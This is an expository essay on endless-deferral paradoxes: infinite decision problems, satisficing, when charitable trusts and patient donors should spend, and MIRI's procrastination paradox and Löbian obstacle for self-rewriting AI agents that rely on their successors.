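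Kowalczyk thinks this is an overreaction and distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, Eve stays in the Garden until one o'clock, then suddenly vanishes if she has accepted every piece. Outcomes in which she has more and more apple in the Garden don't get closer to the outcome in which she is outside it, so they approach an outcome that isn't among her options. Kowalczyk attributes the problem to this missing option and thinks Eve may face a dilemma in which no choice is rational.

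In the other version, each piece of apple Eve takes shortens her stay in the Garden. If she takes the first half, she must leave by 13:30. Taking the next quarter moves her departure to 13:15, the next eighth moves it earlier still, and so on towards 13:00. In this version, her outcomes do approach immediate expulsion. If Eve still accepts every offer, she is willing to give up any amount of time in the Garden for the tiniest sliver of apple, even though she would also give up any amount of apple for a moment longer in the Garden. Kowalczyk thinks such preferences are unreasonable and that it is right to condemn them with money pump arguments.

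Kowalczyk also describes a two-step pump. Someone chooses a number of days in Paradise and is then offered one more day for a small fee. Whatever number they chose, they will pay for a day they could have had for free. The same pump works with the unbounded button, where an agent that had named date 1,000 would pay up to a whole unit to move to date 1,001. Kowalczyk again attributes the problem to the available options, since the agent would avoid the trap if it could choose to stay in Paradise forever.

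The growing cake doesn't fit neatly into either of Kowalczyk's categories. If you compare plans date by date, plans to eat the whole cake later and later approach never eating, because on any given date you eat nothing under the later plans. By that standard, the fault lies in the agent's preferences. If you compare plans by the size of the meal instead, they move away from never eating, because the cake grows with every wait, and the fault lies in the options. We can't use Kowalczyk's distinction to decide whether the preferences or the options are to blame for endless deferral until someone has justified one of these standards.

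A more radical reply denies that Eve's situation is possible. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, called Satan's apple perhaps the most vivid paradox of its kind. In a later post about another infinite game, Pruss treated the paradoxes such games produce as evidence for causal finitism, the thesis that nothing can have infinitely many causes. Eve's expulsion could never happen if the thesis is true, because it would depend on infinitely many choices. But causal finitism doesn't rule out endless deferral. An agent that keeps waiting at the button has made only finitely many choices by any given day, and nothing that ever happens to it depends on infinitely many of them.

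## Choosing when every option has a better one

An agent that can bind itself to a stopping point at the start can avoid both Eve's expulsion and the endless wait at the button. But whichever stopping point it picks, a later one would have been better.

In 1983, John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter wine, which keeps improving forever instead of eventually going bad as fine wine normally does. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces the question. A mortal owner can open the bottle late in life, but an immortal owner can always get better wine by waiting, and gets nothing if the bottle stays closed forever.

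In a case from Arntzenius and colleagues, God offers you any finite lifespan you choose. This isolates the problem better than the deferral puzzles do, because you choose only once. Any remaining difficulty must come from the lack of a best answer.

### When value has a ceiling

An agent that presses the bounded button at date t falls short of the ceiling by (1/2)^t. Pressing at date 10 gets 99.9% of the ceiling, and the shortfall is less than a millionth at date 20 and less than a billionth at date 30. For any positive shortfall the agent is willing to accept, some date is late enough. Mathematicians call a plan that comes within a chosen distance ε of the ceiling "ε-optimal".

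When the utility of a lifespan has a ceiling, Arntzenius and colleagues similarly advise picking a large number, though they admit this is vague. How large depends on how quickly utility approaches the ceiling. If a life of L years is worth L/(L + 100), you need 9,900 years to reach 99% of the maximum utility. If the shortfall instead halves every century, 665 years are enough.

Choosing ε raises the original problem again, since a smaller ε is always better. But the agent can never lose more than ε by its choice, and at the bounded button almost any penalty for waiting creates a best date to press. If each wait subtracts a thousandth of a unit, that date is date 9, because the next wait would add slightly less than a thousandth. At the unbounded button, the agent would still gain 0.999 units from every wait after the same penalty, so there is still no best date.

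### When value has no ceiling

Suppose each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before. The value of a longer life then has no upper limit, so "pick a large number" has no definite meaning. Arntzenius and colleagues say that such advice can be given only relative to an arbitrary threshold. They propose ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational. Asking for two years is better than asking for one, which is better than asking for none.

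The ranking is correct, but it doesn't determine when an agent should stop comparing options. An agent that used it to improve its answer before replying to God could go from a thousand years to a million to a billion and never reply, repeating the problem of endless deferral in its deliberation.

### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s Herbert Simon introduced "satisficing", which means choosing an option that is good enough without looking for the best. Kraay (2013) points out in *Can God Satisfice?* that Simon designed the idea for people who lack the information and computing power to find the best option. An agent at the button knows every payoff, so that justification doesn't apply. Anyone who defends satisficing here has to say that an agent may knowingly take less than it could have had.

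According to Kraay, Pollock thought the wine's owner could rationally drink it on any day when it was good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a similar view in 1989 with the example of a fountain of youth. Its rays give more life and happiness to people who stand closer, but there is no closest possible position. Slote held that some distances are rational to choose even though one could have stood nearer. Every choice at the fountain falls short of ideal rationality, but on his view a choice can do so without being irrational, much as an act can be morally acceptable without being heroic.

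*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka 2014) distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". An outcome may be above some absolute threshold of goodness, or it may be reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. The second meaning works for the bounded button if we measure closeness to the supremum. It doesn't work for the unbounded button, where the agent could always have had a payoff larger by any amount, so a satisficer there needs an absolute threshold.

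That threshold has no obvious source. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, counts an option as good enough if the agent flourishes under it. That gives some guidance about lifespans, and perhaps about wine. But the button gives only units of utility, and after 1,000 units the next is worth as much as the first. An agent that feels it has enough at 1,000 probably doesn't have the utilities that the example assigns to it.

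Tucker also doubts that cases like these support satisficing in general. Suppose Suzy wants only a good life, while Mary wants the best life she can get but must sometimes accept less because it conflicts with something else she cares about. Only Suzy is a satisficer in Tucker's strict sense. If a genie offers someone any degree of well-being they name, that person is more like Mary, because they can aim as high as possible and still have to name some degree. Many philosophers think they may rationally name an arbitrarily high one. It doesn't follow that someone who could have the best available life may choose a merely good one instead.

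Satisficing also shares a weakness with Meacham's rule for Eve, since it permits the agent to stop but doesn't ensure that it will. To ensure that, the agent needs a stricter rule, under which it must press at the first date that is good enough. If that is date 1,000, it gets 1,000 units, but it can't justify setting the threshold there rather than at 2,000.

### When every choice is faulty

Roy Sorensen rejects Pollock's verdict on the wine. Kraay quotes him as writing that "reason declares there is no permissible alternative". On this view the owner faces a rational dilemma, in which every choice is irrational. The argument relies only on the premise that it is irrational to choose an option while knowing that a better one is available. Whichever day the owner chooses to drink the wine, another day would be better, and never drinking it would be worse than drinking it on any day.

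Kraay and Tucker disagree about whether David Schmidtz thinks one can choose rationally when every option has a better one. Schmidtz holds that a choice is rational only if one doesn't recognize clearly better reasons for an alternative, so Kraay groups him with Sorensen, who thinks one can't choose rationally in these cases. Tucker lists him among those who think one can.

Bruce Langtry argues against the dilemma using an offer much like God's, in which a powerful being will extend your life by any finite number of good days you choose. Langtry thinks a correct theory of rationality should recommend that you choose some good number. If so, it shouldn't also recommend against choosing every good number, since you couldn't follow both recommendations.

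In *Against Optimality*, Pollock later made a similar argument about planning in general. He imagines an office robot that must deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 uses slightly fewer resources. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging is better than only delivering it to office 1, and delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still. A planner can nearly always improve a plan in this way, by adding steps towards some unrelated goal. If an agent could adopt a plan only when no competing plan was better, it could hardly ever adopt one. Pollock considers this absurd and rejects the requirement.

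In its place, Pollock proposes that an agent combine all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a "master plan", and change that plan when it finds an improvement. Pollock's *Publications* (2013), an annotated list of his work, describes this decision-making as non-terminating and without a precise target. This suits a robot whose circumstances keep changing. The owner of the wine, however, can always improve a plan to drink on day 100 by changing it to day 101, and an owner who made every such improvement would never open the bottle. For the wine, Pollock's method therefore needs a point at which revision stops.

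Langtry and Pollock show that a standard which every option fails is useless as advice. They don't quite show that Sorensen is wrong, because someone can be at fault even when every option is faulty. But the disagreement has little practical effect. If every choice is irrational, the agent can't avoid irrationality by waiting, because refusing to choose is irrational too. Anyone who accepts the dilemma still has to rank faulty choices by how bad they are, and the ranking will be the one that Arntzenius and colleagues proposed.

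### Leaving it to a coin

Philosophers of religion study this problem because God would face it if every possible world had a better one. Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder suggest that God could set a threshold for worlds worth creating and pick a world above it at random. In their view, God's way of choosing could not have been better, even though a better world was always possible. Kraay objects that defenders of this reply haven't shown that an unsurpassable being can settle for a world that is good enough.

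An agent choosing when to press the button can't give every date after a threshold the same chance, because ordinary probability doesn't allow equal chances over infinitely many dates, so it has to favour some dates over others.

Suppose the agent at the unbounded button tosses a fair coin whenever the available payoff reaches a power of two, which happens at dates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent presses if the coin lands heads and waits for the next power of two if it lands tails. The chance that the agent is still waiting after n tosses is (1/2)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the agent eventually presses with probability 1.

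Its expected utility is nevertheless infinite. It has a 1/2 chance of getting 2 units, a 1/4 chance of getting 4, a 1/8 chance of getting 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

No fixed date can match the coin rule's infinite expected utility, since pressing at date t is worth only t. But there is a better rule. Suppose the agent tosses the coin at the same dates but, after the first heads, waits until the payoff has doubled before pressing. However the coin falls, it gets twice as much as before, such as 4 units instead of 2 or 16 instead of 8. A longer delay would yield even more, so there is no best rule, just as there was no best date. Comparing expected utilities doesn't show the improvement, because both are infinite.

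The infinite expectation also offers little reassurance to an agent that will follow the rule only once. The agent gets 2 units half the time and 4 or fewer three quarters of the time. Pressing at date 1,000 would have yielded more in 511 cases out of 512. Rare, enormous payoffs still make the expectation infinite, but whatever the agent receives will be finite, and so infinitely less than the expectation.

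The agent may not even obey the coin. If the first toss lands heads, pressing now yields 2 units, while ignoring the result and restarting the tosses at date 4 has infinite expected utility. The agent has the same reason to ignore every later heads, and if it always does so, it never presses. The rule therefore helps only an agent willing to follow the coin against its own later calculations, or one that has bound itself by connecting the coin to the button.

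Arntzenius and colleagues describe a further difficulty with infinite expectations, using an example with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays some power of two in dollars, with chances that make its expected value infinite. For a cent, its owner may exchange it for ticket B. If A is worth $1, B is worth $2. Otherwise, B has a 3/7 chance of being worth double and a 4/7 chance of being worth half, which makes it worth about 14% more than A on average. So whatever A is worth, the owner would gain on average by exchanging it. But A is related to B in the same way, so the owner then pays another cent to exchange B for A, and ends up with the original ticket and two cents less. An agent guided by infinite expectations can therefore go wrong even when it has only two options.

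When value has a ceiling, stopping at random does not help, because the value of any random rule is an average of payoffs that are all below the ceiling. With the bounded button, an agent that tossed a coin at every date to decide whether to press would expect about 0.67 units, less than the 0.75 it could get by pressing at date 2.

### Is an arbitrary choice a bad one?

Any stopping point can be criticized as arbitrary. If the agent presses at date 1,000, it can't explain why it didn't press at date 1,001. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real donkey with no reason to prefer either bale would still go to one of them rather than starve.

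The comparison understates the difficulty, because Buridan's bales are equally good, while the agent at the button has a reason not to stop at date 1,000: it would get an extra unit by waiting another day. A possible solution is Tucker's account, on which some reasons make a choice acceptable without making it wrong to choose otherwise. If this is right, the extra unit would justify waiting but wouldn't require it, provided that 1,000 units were already good enough. Critics of satisficing deny that such reasons exist, though Tucker finds little argument for the denial. When the button's payoffs are unbounded, the solution still depends on a threshold for "good enough", which the payoffs don't determine.

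Peter van Inwagen replies more directly that sometimes one simply has to draw a line. He imagines a thousand children with a fatal disease and a limited store of medicine. If the medicine is divided equally, no child gets enough and they all die, so whoever gives it out must treat some children and not others. The example supports drawing an arbitrary line only if there is no precise smallest dose that works. If there were one, whoever gives out the medicine should treat exactly as many children as it could save.

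The reply works better for the button than for the medicine. The agent has no reason to prefer date 1,000 to date 1,001, but it has a strong reason to prefer date 1,000 to never pressing, because pressing then gains it 1,000 units. Every date has the same defect, that a later one is better, so the defect can't be a reason to choose a different date, much less to never press. An agent that insists on fully justifying its exact date will wait forever, which is worse than pressing on any date.

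## Charitable funds that always do better by waiting

The trustees of a charitable fund can face the button problem with real money. If the fund earns compound interest and people go on needing help, the trustees could always help more people by spending the money later, but if they never spend it, they help nobody. Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, raised this as a dilemma for utilitarians, who aim to produce as much welfare as possible.

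Clark (2012), in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, says the puzzle assumes that the world will go on forever and that the fund will grow somewhat faster than famine and poverty. Clark thinks the trustees should settle for a date that is good enough, and that one date stands out, which is when the fund is large enough to end famine and poverty altogether. The fund will eventually reach that size because it grows faster than the problem. Suppose it starts with $1 million and grows by 5% a year, while ending poverty would cost $100 billion now and 2% more each year. The fund would have enough after about 400 years.

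This gives the trustees a goal they can complete, because a trust against poverty has done its job once poverty is gone. The agent at the unbounded button had no such goal, since nothing in the button's payoffs made 1,000 units enough. *The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that this solution fails if the cost of solving the world's problems grows faster than the investment. Even where it works, the trustees let people go hungry for four centuries, and Clark admits that a much earlier date would probably have been good enough too.

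Paul McNamara replied to Landesman later in 1995 with *The Confinement Problem*, named after a difficulty in the logic of obligation. On a simple account, you ought to do whatever you do in all the best outcomes open to you, which gives no guidance when no outcome is best. David Lewis favoured a different rule, on which something is obligatory if it holds in every outcome above some level of goodness. Every outcome better than spending the trust's money in 2100 involves spending it later, so the trustees ought to wait past 2100. By the same reasoning, they ought to wait past every other date. They also ought to spend the money eventually, since never spending it is the worst outcome. They can meet any finite number of these obligations by choosing a late enough date, but they can't meet them all.

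Lewis argued in 1978 that a related problem was a problem for utilitarianism, not for the logic of obligation. The trust example supports this view. The trustee's duties can't all be met because they rest on the assumption that helping more people later is always better, and a trustee who also owes something to people alive now needn't accept that assumption.

### Moller's argument for delay

Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, argues that ordinary donors face the same choice. The argument has five premises:

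1. Preventing a future death is just as important as preventing a present one.
2. For the foreseeable future, poor countries will have people whose lives donors could save.
3. The real cost of saving a life will fall.
4. Donors can increase their real wealth over time.
5. Delay would often benefit the donor.

The first premise is that we should not discount the future, a view Ramsey defended. For the second, Moller cites critics of the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who had proposed ending most preventable deaths in poor countries within decades. The critics pointed out that $2.3 trillion of aid over fifty years had not significantly reduced the problem. The third premise relies on the fact that new products, such as medicines and vaccines, tend to become cheaper as they turn into commodities. An insured bank account is enough to satisfy the fourth.

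The first two premises, together with either the third or the fourth, make a case for waiting. MacAskill (2019), in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, puts the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $3,500. A donor who invests $3,500 at a real return of 5% has about $15,100 after thirty years, enough to save four people instead of one. If the cost of saving a life also falls by 1% a year, the donor can save nearly six.

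The fifth premise adds a selfish reason to wait. Moller imagines a donor with a million dollars who buys a mansion that will rise in value, lives in it for thirty years and leaves the proceeds to charity. This saves more lives than giving at once, and the donor enjoys the mansion in the meantime.

Moller doesn't think rejecting utilitarianism avoids the argument. A rule such as "give when you can save a life at little cost to yourself" doesn't specify when to give, and someone who has decided to give $100 to strangers has reason to give it when it will help most. Many people feel that helping those dying now is more urgent. Moller answers that this feeling is a doubt about the first premise, and that anyone who acts on it will find it harder to explain why we shouldn't use up resources future generations will need.

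### Why the delay need not be endless

Moller recognizes that the argument seems to support waiting forever, and gives several reasons why it might not.

A fund that keeps waiting may outlast the need it was meant to meet. Moller expects people to largely end easily preventable deaths within the next few centuries, and a fund that waits longer than that will have nobody left to save. Poverty might last longer, since some people will always have less than others, but Moller replies that morality may require us only to raise everyone to a certain threshold.

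The trust may also fail. A donor can be confident that a will naming UNICEF will have its intended effect, but not that a trust will pay out correctly in a thousand years. This is plainly true, but it doesn't settle the matter for a donor who counts expected lives. A dollar that grew by 5% a year for a thousand years would become more than a billion trillion dollars, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the trust surviving would seem worth taking. The risk of failure ends the waiting only if it outpaces the fund's growth from year to year. (The size of the sum is also a reason to doubt that any fund could grow like this for so long.)

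Donors may be averse to risk. Moller suggests that someone might prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 201, and might therefore refuse a thousand-year delay "whatever the pay-off". The first preference requires only slight risk aversion, because the gamble saves just half a person more on average, but refusing the delay at any payoff requires much more. On the standard theory of choice under risk, a donor can refuse a gamble however large the payoff only if the value of saving lives has an upper limit. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with a first premise that counts every life equally.

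Finally, early help benefits later generations, because people who survive and stay healthy make their society more productive. Moller treats this as another disadvantage of waiting that the benefits of waiting might still outweigh, and MacAskill explains why they might. Researchers have estimated the yearly return on unconditional cash transfers at 30% to 39%, far more than a donor can earn on the stock market. But recipients don't reinvest all their gains at that rate. As the benefits spread through the economy, their growth slows to roughly that of world output, which MacAskill puts at 2.25% a year. If the donor's fund grows at 5% a year, giving the money in thirty years still does about 2.2 times as much good by any distant date as giving it today.

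Moller doesn't claim that these replies settle the question and grants that indefinite delay might follow in principle. The first reply is the most secure because it gives the problem a last date, although nobody knows when it is.

### How much a patient donor should give each year

In the cases so far, the donor gives away the whole fund at once. A donor who can spend part of it each year faces the cake problem, with each year's grants as a meal. The economist Philip Trammell has studied what such donors should do if they are more patient than everyone else.

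Market returns have to compensate savers for their impatience. If most people discount next year's utility by 3%, expect to be about 2% richer next year, and have a γ of 1, they will save only if the return is about 5%. A donor who cares equally about people at all dates doesn't need the 3% that compensates for impatience, but earns it anyway. Such a donor may still discount slightly in case there are no people left to help. MacAskill mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used 0.1% a year for the possibility of human extinction.

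The formula for the cake, 1 − (βR)^(1/γ)/R, gives the share of the fund to spend each year, with γ now measuring how fast extra giving loses value within a year. With a real return of 5%, the shares are:

| γ | Donor who discounts at 3% | Donor who discounts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no best plan | no best plan |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | no best plan |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 2.5% |

At γ = 1, a $10 million fund gives away $291,000 in its first year if the donor discounts at 3%, but only about $10,000 if the donor discounts at 0.1%. The more patient donor's grants grow by 4.9% a year and the other donor's by 1.9%, so the more patient donor's annual grants overtake the other donor's after about 118 years.

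Most individual donors are in the top row. Someone who pays for a few hundred malaria nets hardly affects how much good the next net does, so twice the money does about twice the good. Landesman's trust also starts there, which is why its trustees have no best date. Once the fund is large enough to use up the best opportunities, extra spending in any one year does less good. The trustees then have a reason to spread their grants over many years, and a best plan exists if γ is high enough to meet the impatience condition. For the donor who discounts at 0.1%, γ must be above about 0.98.

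How long a fund should wait also depends on other donors. Trammell's *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021) considers patient and impatient donors who care about the same cause. In the simplest cases, the patient donors give nothing while the impatient ones fund the work, and start giving when the impatient donors' money runs out.

### When the opportunities change

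Waiting gains nothing if the cost of doing good rises as fast as the fund. MacAskill guesses that the best opportunities are getting worse overall, because the world is growing richer and earlier donors have already taken the easiest ones. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, or about $27 each. Saving a life with malaria nets costs $3,500, about 130 times as much. A donor who had invested money at 7% a year for forty years instead of giving it to the smallpox campaign would have had only 15 times as much to spend. MacAskill says smallpox was an exceptional case, but a donor who always waits will miss such cases.

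A donor might instead wait for a better opportunity, which MacAskill calls "watch then pounce". In his example, giving now is worth 1. Each year, a new opportunity worth 2 has a 10% chance of appearing, and if it doesn't, the value of the ordinary opportunity falls by 20%. The chance that the new opportunity appears within seven years is 52%, so waiting that long for it is worth 1.04.

That figure leaves out what the donor could still do with the money if nothing appeared. If the donor can fall back on the ordinary opportunity, waiting one year is worth 0.92, two years 0.90, five years 1.01 and ten years 1.34. Waiting one or two years is therefore worse than giving now, but waiting five or ten is better.

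The best plan in this problem is to wait until the opportunity appears and then take it. The opportunity appears eventually with probability 1, so the plan is worth 2, and no other plan is worth more. An agent can therefore have good reason to wait with no end date, provided that the event it is waiting for will come and it acts when it does. But the example assumes that the fund earns no interest. If the fund grew by 5% a year and the new opportunity stayed open, the donor would do better by waiting even after it appeared, and there would again be no best time to give.

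Donors who wait may also learn where to give. MacAskill compares the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, $3,500, to the cost of saving one through US government spending, about $7 million. A donor who learned of this difference by waiting would save 2,000 times as many lives per dollar, while thirty years of investment at 5% would multiply the money by only 4.3. Few discoveries can be that large, and a donor who has made them has less reason to keep waiting.

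Giving now can become a way of deferring. MacAskill cofounded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income. It estimates that each dollar it receives brings at least $6 to its recommended charities. Some of the people it recruits also donate to Giving What We Can, which pays for more fundraising. If they gave all their donations to it, the money would multiply but never reach the people it was meant to help. MacAskill notes that in practice a fundraising charity can use only so much money.

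### What has happened to real funds

No finite record can prove endless deferral, since a fund that has paid out nothing so far may still pay tomorrow. The histories of real funds can, however, illustrate the ways in which long waits tend to end.

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. For a hundred years, the cities were to lend the money to young craftsmen at 5% interest. Franklin calculated that each fund would then hold £131,000, and told the cities to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years. By then he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000, to be shared between the city and its state. His plan ended there, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

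In 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million, well short of the £4,061,000 Franklin had hoped for, which was about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. But both funds paid out. Boston used part of its money after the first century to help found a trade school, and Philadelphia chose to spend its final share on scholarships. A third century of growth would have produced larger sums, so Franklin's dates were as arbitrary as any others, but they worked because he bound the cities to them.

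Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, came closer to deferral for its own sake. He left most of his fortune to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. Parliament responded in 1800 with an act limiting how long later trusts could accumulate income. Thellusson's own trust lasted until 1856, by which time litigation and poor management had used up most of the growth. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations* discusses similar limits in American law. In *Modern Charitable Trusts and the Law*, Stinson warns lawyers that disappointed heirs often use the rules against accumulations and perpetuities to challenge charitable gifts.

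American law requires foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, as the National Center for Family Philanthropy explains in *Considering the Question of Perpetuity* (1999). That is more than any share in the table above, so the law makes all those donors give sooner than they would choose to. A foundation that pays out 5% at the start of each year and earns 5% on the rest shrinks by only 0.25% a year, and takes about 277 years to lose half its value. If it earns 7%, it grows, so the law prevents endless deferral but still allows a foundation to last forever.

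Perpetual funds can also do a great deal of good in the meantime. Pendergraft (2020) describes the Hershey Trust Company as a perpetual charitable trust that owns and runs a school in Pennsylvania. The school educates pupils now, even though the trust may never spend its capital.

The greater danger for a long-lived fund is that its purpose drifts. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Good Giving from the Grave* recounts that Charles and Marie Robertson gave Princeton $35 million in stock in 1961 for a graduate program in public affairs, and that their children sued the university in 2002. It also quotes Andrew Carnegie's warning that "no wise man will bind trustees forever" to particular causes, because conditions change. Some trustees stop early because they fear drift. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Life Spans a Vexing Issue* reports that some trustees shut down foundations that could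 have continued, because they expected their replacements to have no connection to the donor.

Julius Rosenwald, the president of Sears, Roebuck, objected to permanent funds for a different reason. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Going for Broke*, Rosenwald thought that as trustees grow old, they care more about conserving the money than about getting the most good out of it. Such trustees would defer out of habit, without calculating that waiting was better. When Rosenwald added 20,000 Sears shares to his own fund in 1927, he required it to close within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died. The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust also had a termination date, and the Jacobs Family Foundation based its termination date on the lifetimes of heirs (Capital Research Center, 1998).

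Many older funds failed. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, a forum comment, argues that the founders of temples, monasteries and clan trusts nearly always meant them to last forever. Most of these institutions were in use from the start, so they had provided some benefit before they failed, but a fund that failed while still accumulating would have provided none.

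None of these funds kept waiting on the grounds that a later date was always better. Law, failure or the donor's instructions ended the wait, or the fund paid out as it went. But some of the legal obstacles are weakening. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, reports that many US states have abolished the rule against perpetuities and that private trusts with no time limit are growing rapidly. Charitable donors can also use a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to registered charities. MacAskill recommends it to people who want to give later, because they get the tax relief at once and can't take the money back for themselves. US law has set no minimum payout for these accounts. A donor who opened one and asked each successor to wait until the fund was larger would nearly recreate Landesman's trust.

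## Agents that rely on their successors to act

A trustee who asks each successor to wait is relying on one of them to spend the money eventually. Researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found that this reliance can fail even when an agent has a formal proof that some successor will act. They were interested in AI systems that rewrite their own code, because such a system must decide whether to trust its replacement. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's note on the problem, "The Procrastination Paradox", among the results of a workshop that December.

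In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a button at least once, at any time. Each day it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will either press the button or have found an argument that someone will press it later, so it doesn't need to press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

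Waiting gains nothing with this button, unlike the first. Pressing on any day is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0, so the agent can attain the supremum of 1 by pressing at once. The agent at the first button went wrong by counting on plans it would later abandon, and it could have seen the mistake by predicting its own later choices. This agent does predict what its successors will do, but it goes wrong because that prediction is false.

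### Trusting a successor's proofs

In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Here the default is to press the button and the alternative is to wait. The agent's successor tomorrow may also wait because of such a proof, so the agent can justify waiting today only if it can show that whatever its successor proves is true.

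A formal theory is a set of axioms from which one derives theorems by fixed rules. Peano arithmetic (PA), for example, is a standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC is the usual theory of sets. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. An agent that trusts all of its successor's proofs accepts that the successor's theory is sound.

An agent can't prove that a successor using the agent's own theory will prove only true statements. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind proves even its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, which is stronger, a theory that proves "if S is provable here, then S is true" also proves S. A theory that proved this conditional for every statement S would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

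If both versions use ZFC, today's version can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe this as how ZFC solves the paradox. But for the same reason, the agent can't justify handing over to a successor that is obviously safe, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

If each agent in the line used a different theory, theory 0 could prove theory 1 sound, theory 1 could prove theory 2 sound, and so on, so that no theory would have to prove its own soundness. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed such a series, but Benja Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that its theories are consistent but unsound. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that every endless series of this kind has the same defect, because all its theories have only nonstandard models.

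### Numbers beyond all the ordinary ones

A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms hold. The standard model of arithmetic contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains numbers larger than all of these.

We can show that arithmetic allows such numbers by adding to PA a new symbol *a* and infinitely many axioms stating that *a* is larger than 0, larger than 1, larger than 2 and so on. *Integers can be infinite* gives a short proof that the extended theory is consistent if PA is. Any proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of the new axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies all of those. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, so the extended theory has one.

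Some consistent theories have only nonstandard models. *Nonstandard Arithmetic* (2020) gives the example of Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but it doesn't lead to a contradiction, because PA can't prove its own consistency. In any model of the theory, some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA. No ordinary number encodes such a proof, so this one must be larger than every ordinary number.

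### The theorem on endless trust

The button can be used to prove the theorem. Suppose a program can list the theories, each theory includes PA, and agent n uses theory n. Each agent presses the button unless its theory proves that some later agent presses it.

1. Theory n proves that agent n + 1 will either press or wait. If agent n + 1 waits, theory n + 1 proves that some agent after it presses.
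2. Theory n also proves that theory n + 1 is sound. So if agent n + 1 waits, some agent after it really does press.
3. In both cases some agent after agent n presses. Theory n has now proved this, so agent n waits.
4. The same argument applies to every agent, so they all wait.
5. Every theory has therefore proved something false about the ordinary numbers, and the standard model is not a model of any of them.

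The theories needn't be inconsistent. Theory 0 can prove that any particular agent, such as agent 1,000, waits, but it also proves that some agent presses. In any model of theory 0, the agent that presses must have a number larger than every ordinary number, so the press comes after every day that will ever arrive.

### Certainty without a press

The problem remains when probabilities replace proofs. Fallenstein and Soares note that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, fails the button problem in almost the same way.

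The failure is easier to follow with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the same oracle (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). Given a program and a probability, it reports whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is above or below that probability. If the two are equal, it may give either answer, which is how it avoids contradictions.

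Suppose each agent gets 1 unit of utility if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Pressing guarantees the unit, so an agent must press if the chance that a later agent will press is below 1. If that chance is exactly 1, the agent is indifferent and may do either.

Let B(n) be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent n or a later agent presses. If B(n) were below 1, B(n + 1) would be too, because B(n + 1) is the probability of a press by one of the agents after n. Agent n would then have to press, which would make B(n) equal to 1, a contradiction. So B(n) must be 1 for every n, and every agent is certain that a later one will press.

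Because of this certainty, every agent can wait. If they all wait, B(n) must equal B(n + 1) for every n, which holds because every value is 1. The program for B(n) only checks agent n and queries the oracle about the program for B(n + 1), so it never examines the whole line. The Bellman equation for the endless stopping problem allowed false values for the same reason.

A rule to press when indifferent would solve this version, as a similar rule did for the borderline cake. But it wouldn't help if the agent lost 0.01 units by pressing. An agent certain that a later one would press would then strictly prefer to wait, and it would still be consistent for every agent to be certain of this and for none to press.

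### A line that must end

One reply is that the chain of trust has no base case. Each agent relies on the next, and no agent is guaranteed to press independently of its successors. In a finite line, the last agent has nobody to rely on, so it presses, and the earlier agents were right to expect that someone would.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a finite chain of theories in which theory 0 is ZFC and each higher theory adds axioms stating that the theory below it is sound. An agent with theory 7 can hand over to a successor with theory 6, and so on down to theory 0. When these agents face the button, the first seven wait, and the eighth, which has theory 0, presses it because it can't prove that any later agent will.

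It is enough for the line to be well-founded, meaning that the handovers can't go on forever, even if nobody knows in advance how many there will be. For example, the first agent could let its successor name any whole number, however large, and require each later agent to name a smaller one. The handovers would have to end because the numbers would eventually run out.

This guarantees a press but limits what the agents can do. An agent that starts with theory 7 can justify only seven rewrites of itself, even if an eighth would be just as safe, and Fallenstein and Soares consider this unsatisfactory.

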